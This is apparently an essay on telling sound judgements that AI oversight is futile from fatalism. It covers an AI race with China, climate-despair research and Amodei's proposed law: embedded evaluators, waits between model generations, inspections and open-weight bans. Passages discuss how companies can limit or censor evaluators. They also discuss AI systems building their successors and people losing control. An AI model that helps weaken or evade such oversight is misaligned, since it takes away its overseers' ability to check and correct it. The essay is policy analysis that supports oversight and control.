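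The companies have an interest in the story of a race to superintelligence, but a better reason to doubt it is that China may not be in that race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that "only Washington appears to be promulgating" the story. It is hard to prove that China isn't racing, since a government can pursue a goal without announcing it, and Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to build superintelligence. But a company's ambitions are different from a national project, and treating them as the same could provoke China into starting one.

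The Bennett School (2026) at the University of Cambridge published a collection of essays against describing AI as an arms race. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors think this description is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

The Cold War missile race is a partial example. In the late 1950s, American intelligence officials expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, and politicians warned of a "missile gap". By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped reduce the official estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union eventually built even more. The false belief was not the only cause, since Soviet leaders had boasted about their missiles and had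 other reasons to want more. But Americans prepared for a large Soviet force before it existed, which gave the Soviet Union another reason to build one.

### An experiment with an imaginary race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a simple race and asked each person to choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved a player forward 1 step, while unsafe development moved the player 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. But each unsafe choice increased the player's own risk of a setback at the end if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

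Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose unsafe development less often when the risk was higher. They found no significant difference between the groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent. A measure of how much players liked taking risks did not predict their choices either.

Across nearly 2,900 decisions by 338 people, a player was more likely to choose unsafe development if the opponent had done so in the previous round. In the most detailed analysis, this multiplied the odds by about 1.8, enough to turn a 50 percent chance into about 65 percent. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, and those who began with an unsafe choice tended to make more unsafe choices later.

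If two players copy each other's last move and both start the same way, whether safely or unsafely, they will play that way forever. A pessimistic first move could therefore set the course of the whole game, as one would expect in a self-fulfilling race.

The experiment is only suggestive. The relevant results come from an exploratory analysis, so other researchers need to replicate them. The players were also responding to what their opponents had done, and the experiment did not manipulate what they expected their opponents to do. The risk was private, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm everyone. A person playing for a small reward may also behave very differently from the head of a company or a government.

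### Evidence from climate change

The best evidence that people underestimate each other's willingness to contribute comes from a climate change survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, published by Peter Andre and colleagues in 2024. About 69 percent said they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, but respondents on average guessed that only 43 percent of their fellow citizens would.

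A gap of this size could easily change someone's choice in an assurance game. With the payoffs in the original table, someone who correctly put the chance of cooperation at 69 percent would cooperate, while someone who put it at 43 percent would not. The researchers also found that people who expected more of others were more willing to contribute, although this may partly be because generous people assume that others are like them. The survey may also overstate how many people would contribute, because saying yes is much easier than paying every month.

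The same gap may not exist for AI. A citizen has little information about what millions of strangers would do, but the few companies at the frontier watch each other closely and hire each other's staff, so they may predict their rivals' behavior more accurately. The letter in July suggests that even insiders can be surprised, but it doesn't show how much they had underestimated each other.

Frightening people is different from telling them that others won't help. In a trial also published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues compared 11 ways of encouraging climate action among about 59,000 participants in 63 countries. One was a gloomy message about the consequences of climate change, which increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12 percent, more than any other message did. But people who read it did less of a tedious task that paid for planting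 real trees.

Gloom may make people talk more and do less, but several of the other messages also reduced tree planting, so something else may have caused the drop. People who had just spent time on an extra exercise may have had less patience for another one. The trial also doesn't test fatalism directly, because the gloomy message described a danger and did not claim that action was useless.

### Whether fear of AI makes people give up

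Surveys about AI give little sign that fear leads to resignation. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), about 60 percent of people who considered current regulation too lax strongly feared AI becoming uncontrollable, compared with 29 percent of those who considered it appropriate. Among those who found regulation too lax, 93 percent supported specific legal rules for AI. If fear usually made people give up on rules, one would expect it to be less common among people who find regulation too lax.

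These figures do not show whether fear leads people to want stricter rules or dissatisfaction with the rules makes them more afraid. More importantly, someone may fear that AI could become uncontrollable because nobody is regulating it properly. A fatalist holds the much stronger belief that AI will become uncontrollable whatever governments do, and researchers rarely measure that belief.

Questions in other surveys have covered attitudes toward AI and its regulation without measuring whether people expect regulation to work. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) began by asking people whether AI is a risk or an opportunity, how predictable its consequences are, whether it requires regulation, and whether their country should cooperate with others at some cost to its sovereignty. A respondent could call AI very risky and say it badly needs regulation, yet expect any regulation to fail.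 *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) came closer, using a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine whether trust in the government to control AI predicted support for slowing or banning it. But someone may distrust the people in office and still believe a law would work under a better regulator.

There is therefore little direct evidence that fatalism weakens coalitions for AI safety. There are individual accounts, such as Jacob Coxon's impression that fatalism kept his former colleagues at Anthropic in their jobs, and plausible mechanisms from banks, games and climate surveys. A proper test would randomly assign people to be told either that advanced AI is inevitable or only that it is dangerous, then measure whether they sign petitions, give money or turn down jobs. It would also have to follow them for months, because a message that discourages people for an afternoon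 may have no lasting effect on a movement.

Such a test might show that fatalism has little effect on committed campaigners. Yudkowsky, for example, has expected disaster for years and is still campaigning. Fatalism may have more effect on people who have never joined a campaign, and their absence is much harder to notice.

### False hope

Optimism can be just as mistaken. In the original game, suppose a developer believes there is an 80 percent chance that its rival will pace, when the true chance is 30 percent. The developer will pace and get 1.2 on average, when it would have got 2.3 by racing. If the true chance were 90 percent and the developer believed it was 50, it would race and get 2.9 instead of 3.6. With these figures, the developer loses more from misplaced trust (1.1) than from misplaced suspicion (0.7).

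Biological weapons are a real example. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and three years later dozens of countries signed a treaty that banned such weapons but had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

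The Americans lost less by trusting than one might expect, because they thought biological weapons had little military use and they still had nuclear ones. In the game, this means x was small. A country that stopped developing advanced AI in reliance on a similar promise might lose much more if its rival cheated.

False hope can also lead a coalition to choose the wrong campaign. Suppose campaigners have the resources to fight for only one of two measures, a treaty that would prevent 100 units of harm or a testing law that would prevent 10. If they think the treaty has a 20 percent chance and the law a 50 percent chance, the treaty's expected benefit looks four times as large, at 20 units compared with 5. But if the treaty's true chance is 1 percent, they have chosen an expected benefit of 1 unit over one of 5. They may also lose supporters who feel that years of work were wasted, which would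 make the next campaign harder.

Nate Soares of MIRI had a related worry about "Pacing the Frontier". He was glad that the signers admitted society might need to buy time, but objected to their talk of developing "security measures" and strengthening oversight. He thought these phrases would make readers feel that ordinary methods could handle the problem. He considers human security measures futile once AI starts improving itself rapidly. Mowshowitz thought the vague wording was deliberate and correct, because it let people with very different fears sign the same letter. The vagueness helped show how many people would support some kind of coordination, but they could still disagree later about what the extra time was for.

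## How to tell a sound futility judgement from fatalism

People who cling to a hopeless campaign and people who dismiss a workable law often reach a verdict before looking for evidence. Six questions help to catch this mistake, and anyone who calls a form of AI oversight futile should be able to answer all of them.

1. Has the speaker named the goal? Someone who dismisses a testing law because it "won't stop AI" fails this test if the law's purpose is to give hospitals time to repair their software.
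2. Has anyone measured the cause of failure? "Others will do it anyway" is a claim about amounts and dates. The critics of American encryption controls pass, because researchers counted the foreign alternatives. A person who says that China will carry on, without estimating how much of the lost work it would replace or how soon, fails.
3. Would the measure still fail if everyone expected it to work? Criminals can copy a published model whatever anyone believes, so the claim that nobody can recall it passes. The claim that companies won't slow down because none of them trusts the others fails, since more trust would make it false.
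4. Has anyone tried the measure with real penalties and funding? New York's law on hiring software had fines but hardly any inspection, so a critic who cites its poor results against all AI laws fails. Many AI measures are new, and for those the critic needs a comparable case.
5. Has the speaker said what would change the verdict? A view that fits every possible outcome does not rest on evidence. Amodei only half passes with his optimism about safety. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but the promise comes without any description of the evidence that would convince the company.
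6. Is there a better use of the effort? Even a measure that works a little can be the wrong choice if the same people could achieve more elsewhere. A critic fails this test by recommending an alternative that has even less chance of happening.

A claim that fails a test may still be true, but the speaker has not yet given a good reason to believe it. Fatalists usually fail the tests on measurement and on what would change their minds, because they assume without evidence that the outcome is fixed. Supporters of an oversight measure should face the same tests, so anyone who promises that a law will work should also say what would show that it had not.

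### Speakers with something to gain

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan for AI legislation "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that serves the companies it should control. Sacks argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of complying, while the many businesses that make small custom models cannot.

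Sacks's objection is stronger if a law treats every company alike. A $10 million audit would cost 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, and all the revenue of a company that earns $10 million. The objection is much weaker against a law that covers only frontier developers. But exempting small models has a drawback, because, as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and alter. Either way, Sacks is making a jeopardy argument about competition, not a futility argument.

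Some people who want regulation are just as suspicious of Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and can be revised whenever they get in its way. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), Anthropic reportedly showed lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government act against advanced models only when a catastrophic risk was imminent. Such a limit would benefit Anthropic, which sells advanced models.

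A speaker's stake in a claim affects how much weight a listener should give to the mere fact that the speaker made it. If Anthropic would praise embedded evaluators whether or not they worked, its praise is no evidence either way, and the listener has to look at what the evaluators have found.

Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence than statements. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, which a company would be less likely to do if its concern were only for show. Amodei also opposes a broad ban on state AI laws, although big companies usually prefer a single national rule. That is only weak evidence against the capture theory, because differing state laws would be hardest on small competitors.

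The same caution applies to the critics. Sacks could be right, but he has spent much of his career investing in start-ups, which would bear the costs he describes. A charity that raises money to prevent a catastrophe could also be right, but it has a reason to describe the catastrophe as likely and still avoidable.

### Low odds are not futility

An attempt is worth making when

p × V + I − K > B,

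where p is its chance of success, V the value of succeeding, I the value of what the attempt teaches even if it fails, K its cost, and B the net benefit of the best other use of the same effort.

Suppose a charity can spend $2 million on a year's campaign for a law that requires embedded evaluators (the figures are invented). The campaign has a 5 percent chance of success, and the law would prevent $100 million of harm after subtracting the cost of compliance. Even if the campaign failed, the charity would learn which legislators might support a weaker law, knowledge it values at $0.5 million. The expected net benefit is 5 + 0.5 − 2, or $3.5 million. If the charity spent the money on repairing hospital software instead, it would prevent $4 million of harm, for a net benefit of $2 million. It should therefore choose the campaign, even though the campaign will probably fail.

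A year later, the campaign has failed and an election has removed the law's main sponsors. The chance of success is now 1 percent. The charity has learned most of what it can from campaigning, so I has fallen to $0.1 million. Another year of campaigning would have an expected net loss of $0.9 million, while the hospital repairs would still have a net benefit of $2 million. The charity should now give up the campaign, even though the law would work as well as before if it passed. The $2 million it has already spent should not affect the decision.

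With these later figures, the hospital repairs become the better choice once the campaign's chance of success drops below 3.9 percent. The campaign remains better than doing nothing until its chance drops below 1.9 percent. Between 1.9 and 3.9 percent, the charity should switch projects, but a critic who called the campaign pointless would be wrong.

Even if a law might prevent human extinction, the enormous V does not make every campaign for it worthwhile, because the same value applies to every other way of preventing extinction, so B grows too. The decision then depends on which project reduces the risk most for the money, and a campaign with a one in a million chance of success will rarely be that project.

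### How much bad news should make someone quit

A failure is weak evidence of futility when even a good attempt usually fails, so the charity's lost campaign was much less informative than the election. Suppose the charity began by thinking that Congress was equally likely to be receptive, with a 10 percent chance of passing the law each year, or closed, with no chance. The overall chance of success is then the original 5 percent. After one failure, the chance that Congress is receptive falls from 50 to about 47 percent, and the chance of success in the next year falls only to 4.7 percent. Without other bad news, it would take five failures in a row to bring that chance below 3.9 percent.

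VandeHei and Allen point out that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. But Congress hardly ever passes a major law that quickly, so the delay is weak evidence about whether it can pass one.

In *Grit* (2019), the philosophers Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul ask when a person should abandon a hard goal. They think people often quit because they lose confidence rather than willpower. A doctoral student who gets a poor grade, misses deadlines and waits too long for feedback may conclude that she will never finish. Such evidence is real but rarely conclusive, and reasonable people can disagree about how much it should change a belief.

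Morton and Paul call this amount an evidential threshold. They argue that someone committed to a hard goal can reasonably set it higher than an impartial observer would. Hard goals nearly always involve periods when success looks unlikely, and a person who quit during the first one would seldom achieve anything difficult.

They do not defend stubbornness, though. The student should still keep track of bad news and use it to change how she works, and if enough accumulates, she should lower her confidence sharply. A commitment also doesn't erase what a person already knew. An adult who has tried many times and never run a mile in under ten minutes cannot reasonably expect a career as a world-class runner just because they have resolved to have one.

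People with little to fall back on may need a lower threshold for giving up. A poor student who persists with a course and fails it could lose his funding and have to leave college, a risk a richer student doesn't face. Campaigners for AI oversight are short of time and money, so by the same reasoning they should be quick to drop a failing bill, even if they are slow to drop the aim behind it. The higher threshold also applies only to people who have to keep themselves motivated. A legislator judging whether a law would work, or a donor choosing between campaigns, has no such reason to discount bad news.

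Berislav Marušić objects in *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) that Morton and Paul leave it unclear how a person's reasoning before she commits should fit with her reasoning afterwards. This is a practical problem for campaigns, because evidence that would have kept a group from starting may not make it stop. The group can reduce the problem by writing down, before it starts, what it would count as failure.

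### Despair about climate change

The political theorist Catriona McKinnon, in *Climate Change* (2014), examines two beliefs that make people despair of cutting their own greenhouse-gas emissions. One is that nothing they could do would make a difference. The other is that they cannot do the things that would.

McKinnon uses a case from the philosopher Shelly Kagan to argue against the belief that nothing makes a difference. A thousand switches control an electric current through a victim, and each adds so little that the victim seems unable to notice it. Yet the victim feels nothing when all the switches are off and terrible pain when they are all on, so at least one switch must make a noticeable difference. McKinnon concludes that any person's emissions could be the ones that matter, and that this possibility is enough to justify hope.

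The mere possibility that an act makes a difference cannot justify a large sacrifice, but its average effect might. If the thousand switches together cause 1,000 units of pain, each causes one unit on average, even if most cause none. This reasoning works only if nobody else would flip the switch instead. It is a good reply to Glover's bandits, who each say that one bean is too little to matter, but not to his weapons scientist, who expects someone else to take the job.

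McKinnon follows the philosopher David Estlund in holding that a person can do something if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. Someone who can't bring herself to try may therefore be unwilling rather than unable. Estlund imagines a man called Bill who asks whether his selfishness excuses him from being less selfish. It does not, and it still would not if everyone else had the same excuse.

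Many people who say that Congress can't regulate AI mean that it won't. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence", a kind of unwillingness. Legislators can't use their own unwillingness as an excuse, but a campaigner has to treat it like any other obstacle, because it lowers the chance of success.

McKinnon also argues that despair can be self-fulfilling. A person at the edge of a crevasse is more likely to get across if she believes she can make the jump. This is plausible when the gap is close to the limit of what she can jump. If it is twice that wide, her confidence will lead her to jump and fall. McKinnon accepts that people are better off abandoning hopes that really are impossible.

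Two other philosophers, Menges and Altehenger, argue in *The Value of Climate Despair* that despair has some value as a particularly apt way of recognising how severe the situation is. A person can accept this and keep working, because grief over past damage is not a prediction about what people can still save.

### Whether to voice a discouraging forecast

McKinnon told The Irish Times (2022) that she faces this problem when she teaches climate justice. "You can't sugar the pill", she said, because students have to know how much danger they are in. But she saw a real risk of pushing them into despair that would leave them unable to act.

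If a measure will fail whatever people believe, a forecaster should say so plainly. Nobody can recall an AI model once it has been published, and campaigners who are never told this will waste money trying. The charity in the example would also have wasted a second $2 million if its advisers had hidden the effect of the election to keep up morale.

When belief affects the outcome, an unqualified forecast can do harm. Saying that the United States and China will probably race could make each government less willing to trust the other. If the forecaster also thinks both would slow down given a way to check on each other, leaving that out makes the forecast misleading as well as discouraging. It is better to give the odds and say what would change them. Inflating the odds would be worse still, because people who found out would have less reason to believe the next warning.

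Forecasters should also say how unsure they are. McKinnon's paper opens with research suggesting that Arctic summer sea ice could be gone as early as 2015, followed by a huge release of methane. The ice did not vanish in 2015 or the decade after. The researchers had given an early possible date, but a reader who took it as the expected date might have given up for no good reason.

### Amodei's outline for a law

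Amodei published his legislative outline on 30 November 2026, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. It has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI systems from fully taking over the development of their successors, and general pacing of the frontier. VandeHei and Allen report that a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases.

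*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but considers the standards Anthropic holds up as an example "woefully inadequate".

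Sacks prefers product liability to government approval, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. In *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Amodei thinks liability is necessary but not enough, and his argument is the better one when a catastrophe would cause more damage than any company could pay for.

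The outline's prospects look poor. Terry describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, although the heads of OpenAI published their own call for shared limits on the same day. Binding rules are still conceivable, however. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, which Amodei opposes. This evidence concerns whether a law will pass, so claims that particular measures are futile need separate evidence.

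### Evaluators inside companies

Karpf argues that embedded evaluators achieve nothing unless the government backs them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because the law requires it and regulators can impose heavy fines. Karpf has also seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth of that will eventually apply to Anthropic, and that one who earns the same from Anthropic's own backers is hardly independent. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

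This is a good case against relying on voluntary evaluators, and Karpf made it before Amodei proposed requiring them by law. But a legal requirement would not solve everything. Karpf's example of failed monitoring is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts. The law required Enron to have an outside auditor, but Enron chose the firm and paid it, including large fees for consulting. An AI law should therefore not let companies choose or pay their own evaluators.

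METR's investigation at OpenAI suggests that outsiders with good access can learn a great deal, but Anthropic's removal of important material from a METR report suggests that a company can still limit what the public learns. A regulator could test the evaluators by having a few employees plant 20 faults in a company's safety records and training systems. If the evaluators reported 15, it would be hard to call the arrangement futile as a way to detect problems. If they reported two, Karpf would be right about that company. The regulator would also need to check whether the company fixed the problems the evaluators found.

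For now, the claim that oversight is futile is plausible for voluntary evaluators whose reports a company can censor, but unproven for evaluators with legal powers and public funding.

### A wait between model generations

The reason for waiting is that AI already does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It warns that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control.

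Let c be the number of days a developer needs to turn one generation of models into the next, and w the length of the wait. If the developer makes no progress during the wait, it moves at

c / (c + w)

of its former speed. With a 90-day wait, a developer that needs 180 days per generation slows to two thirds of its former speed. If AI cut the 180 days to 30, the same wait would slow it to a quarter. The rule would therefore be a fairly light brake today and a strong one if AI began to improve itself rapidly, which is when a brake would matter most.

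A critic can fairly reply that developers could keep working with the previous model, or update a model in small steps and deny that any step produced a new model. Foreign developers would not have to wait at all. If Chinese companies kept their present speed, one 90-day wait could use up a three-month American lead, and an eight-month lead would run out during the third wait.

Nobody has tried a compulsory wait, so the evidence for these objections comes from reasoning and from the measured leads. Anthropic's six-week delay could provide a little more if the company published its original schedule and its progress during the delay. If a law required the wait, regulators could compare the time between model generations before and after it took effect, and check how much of the new model's computing time went into developing its successor. If that computing time was near zero but the next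 model arrived just as soon, the wait would be futile as a way to slow development. It could still be useful if evaluators used the 90 days to find faults that developers then repaired.

The evidence suggests that the United States could not keep up the wait alone for many generations unless its companies were also moving faster than China's, but it does not support calling the wait futile.

### A pacing agreement between the United States and China

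Here the pessimist says that China would refuse to sign, or would sign and cheat, and inspectors would find out too late. With leads of only a few months, late discovery would indeed be dangerous, and the two governments have so far agreed only on ways to talk about AI and report incidents. But the claim does poorly on two of the tests. Nobody has tried such an agreement with inspections and penalties, and if the two countries are in an assurance game, it might succeed if both expected it to.

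Amodei wants to negotiate with China and restrict its access to chips at the same time. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The published evidence doesn't show whether the restrictions would give China a reason to bargain or convince it that any agreement was really meant to keep it behind.

We would learn more from a small trial than from further argument. The United States and China could each open one large data centre to the other's inspectors for 60 days, with visits at a few days' notice. If China refused several fair versions of this offer, or inspectors caught it hiding a large training run, the case for futility would be much stronger. If both sides complied, the claim that neither would ever accept inspection would be false, though a full agreement could still fail over secret sites. If the United States refused,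 that would not be evidence of what China would do.

A full agreement may be unlikely, but giving up before trying a trial would be fatalism, because a trial would take few resources compared with what could be learned from it.

### A ban on open-weight models

The futility claim is correct for models that developers have already published, because nobody can recall them. Campaigners should instead work on defences, such as repairing vulnerable software.

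An American ban on future releases would work only a little better against foreign criminals or spies, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The foreign availability test used in export law would probably count against such a ban, at least for skills at which Chinese models match the American models being withheld. The ban would also take useful models away from researchers, small businesses and security teams. Closed-model companies such as Anthropic would gain customers, which is a reason to check their arguments for a ban with particular care.

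If China and the few other countries able to train such models joined the ban, the argument from foreign supply would lose most of its force. A narrower rule might be enough, such as a ban on releasing models that exceed a set level of skill at cyberattacks or weapons design. Moonshot's decision to limit its own model suggests that such a rule is conceivable in China.

To settle the question, researchers could track how far the best downloadable model lags behind the best closed one on dangerous skills. On cyberattacks, the lag was recently about six or seven months by one estimate. If it stayed at that level for two years after an American ban, while foreign developers kept releasing models, the ban would have failed to keep those skills from criminals. If the lag grew to two years after an international ban, defenders would have gained well over a year to prepare for each new danger.
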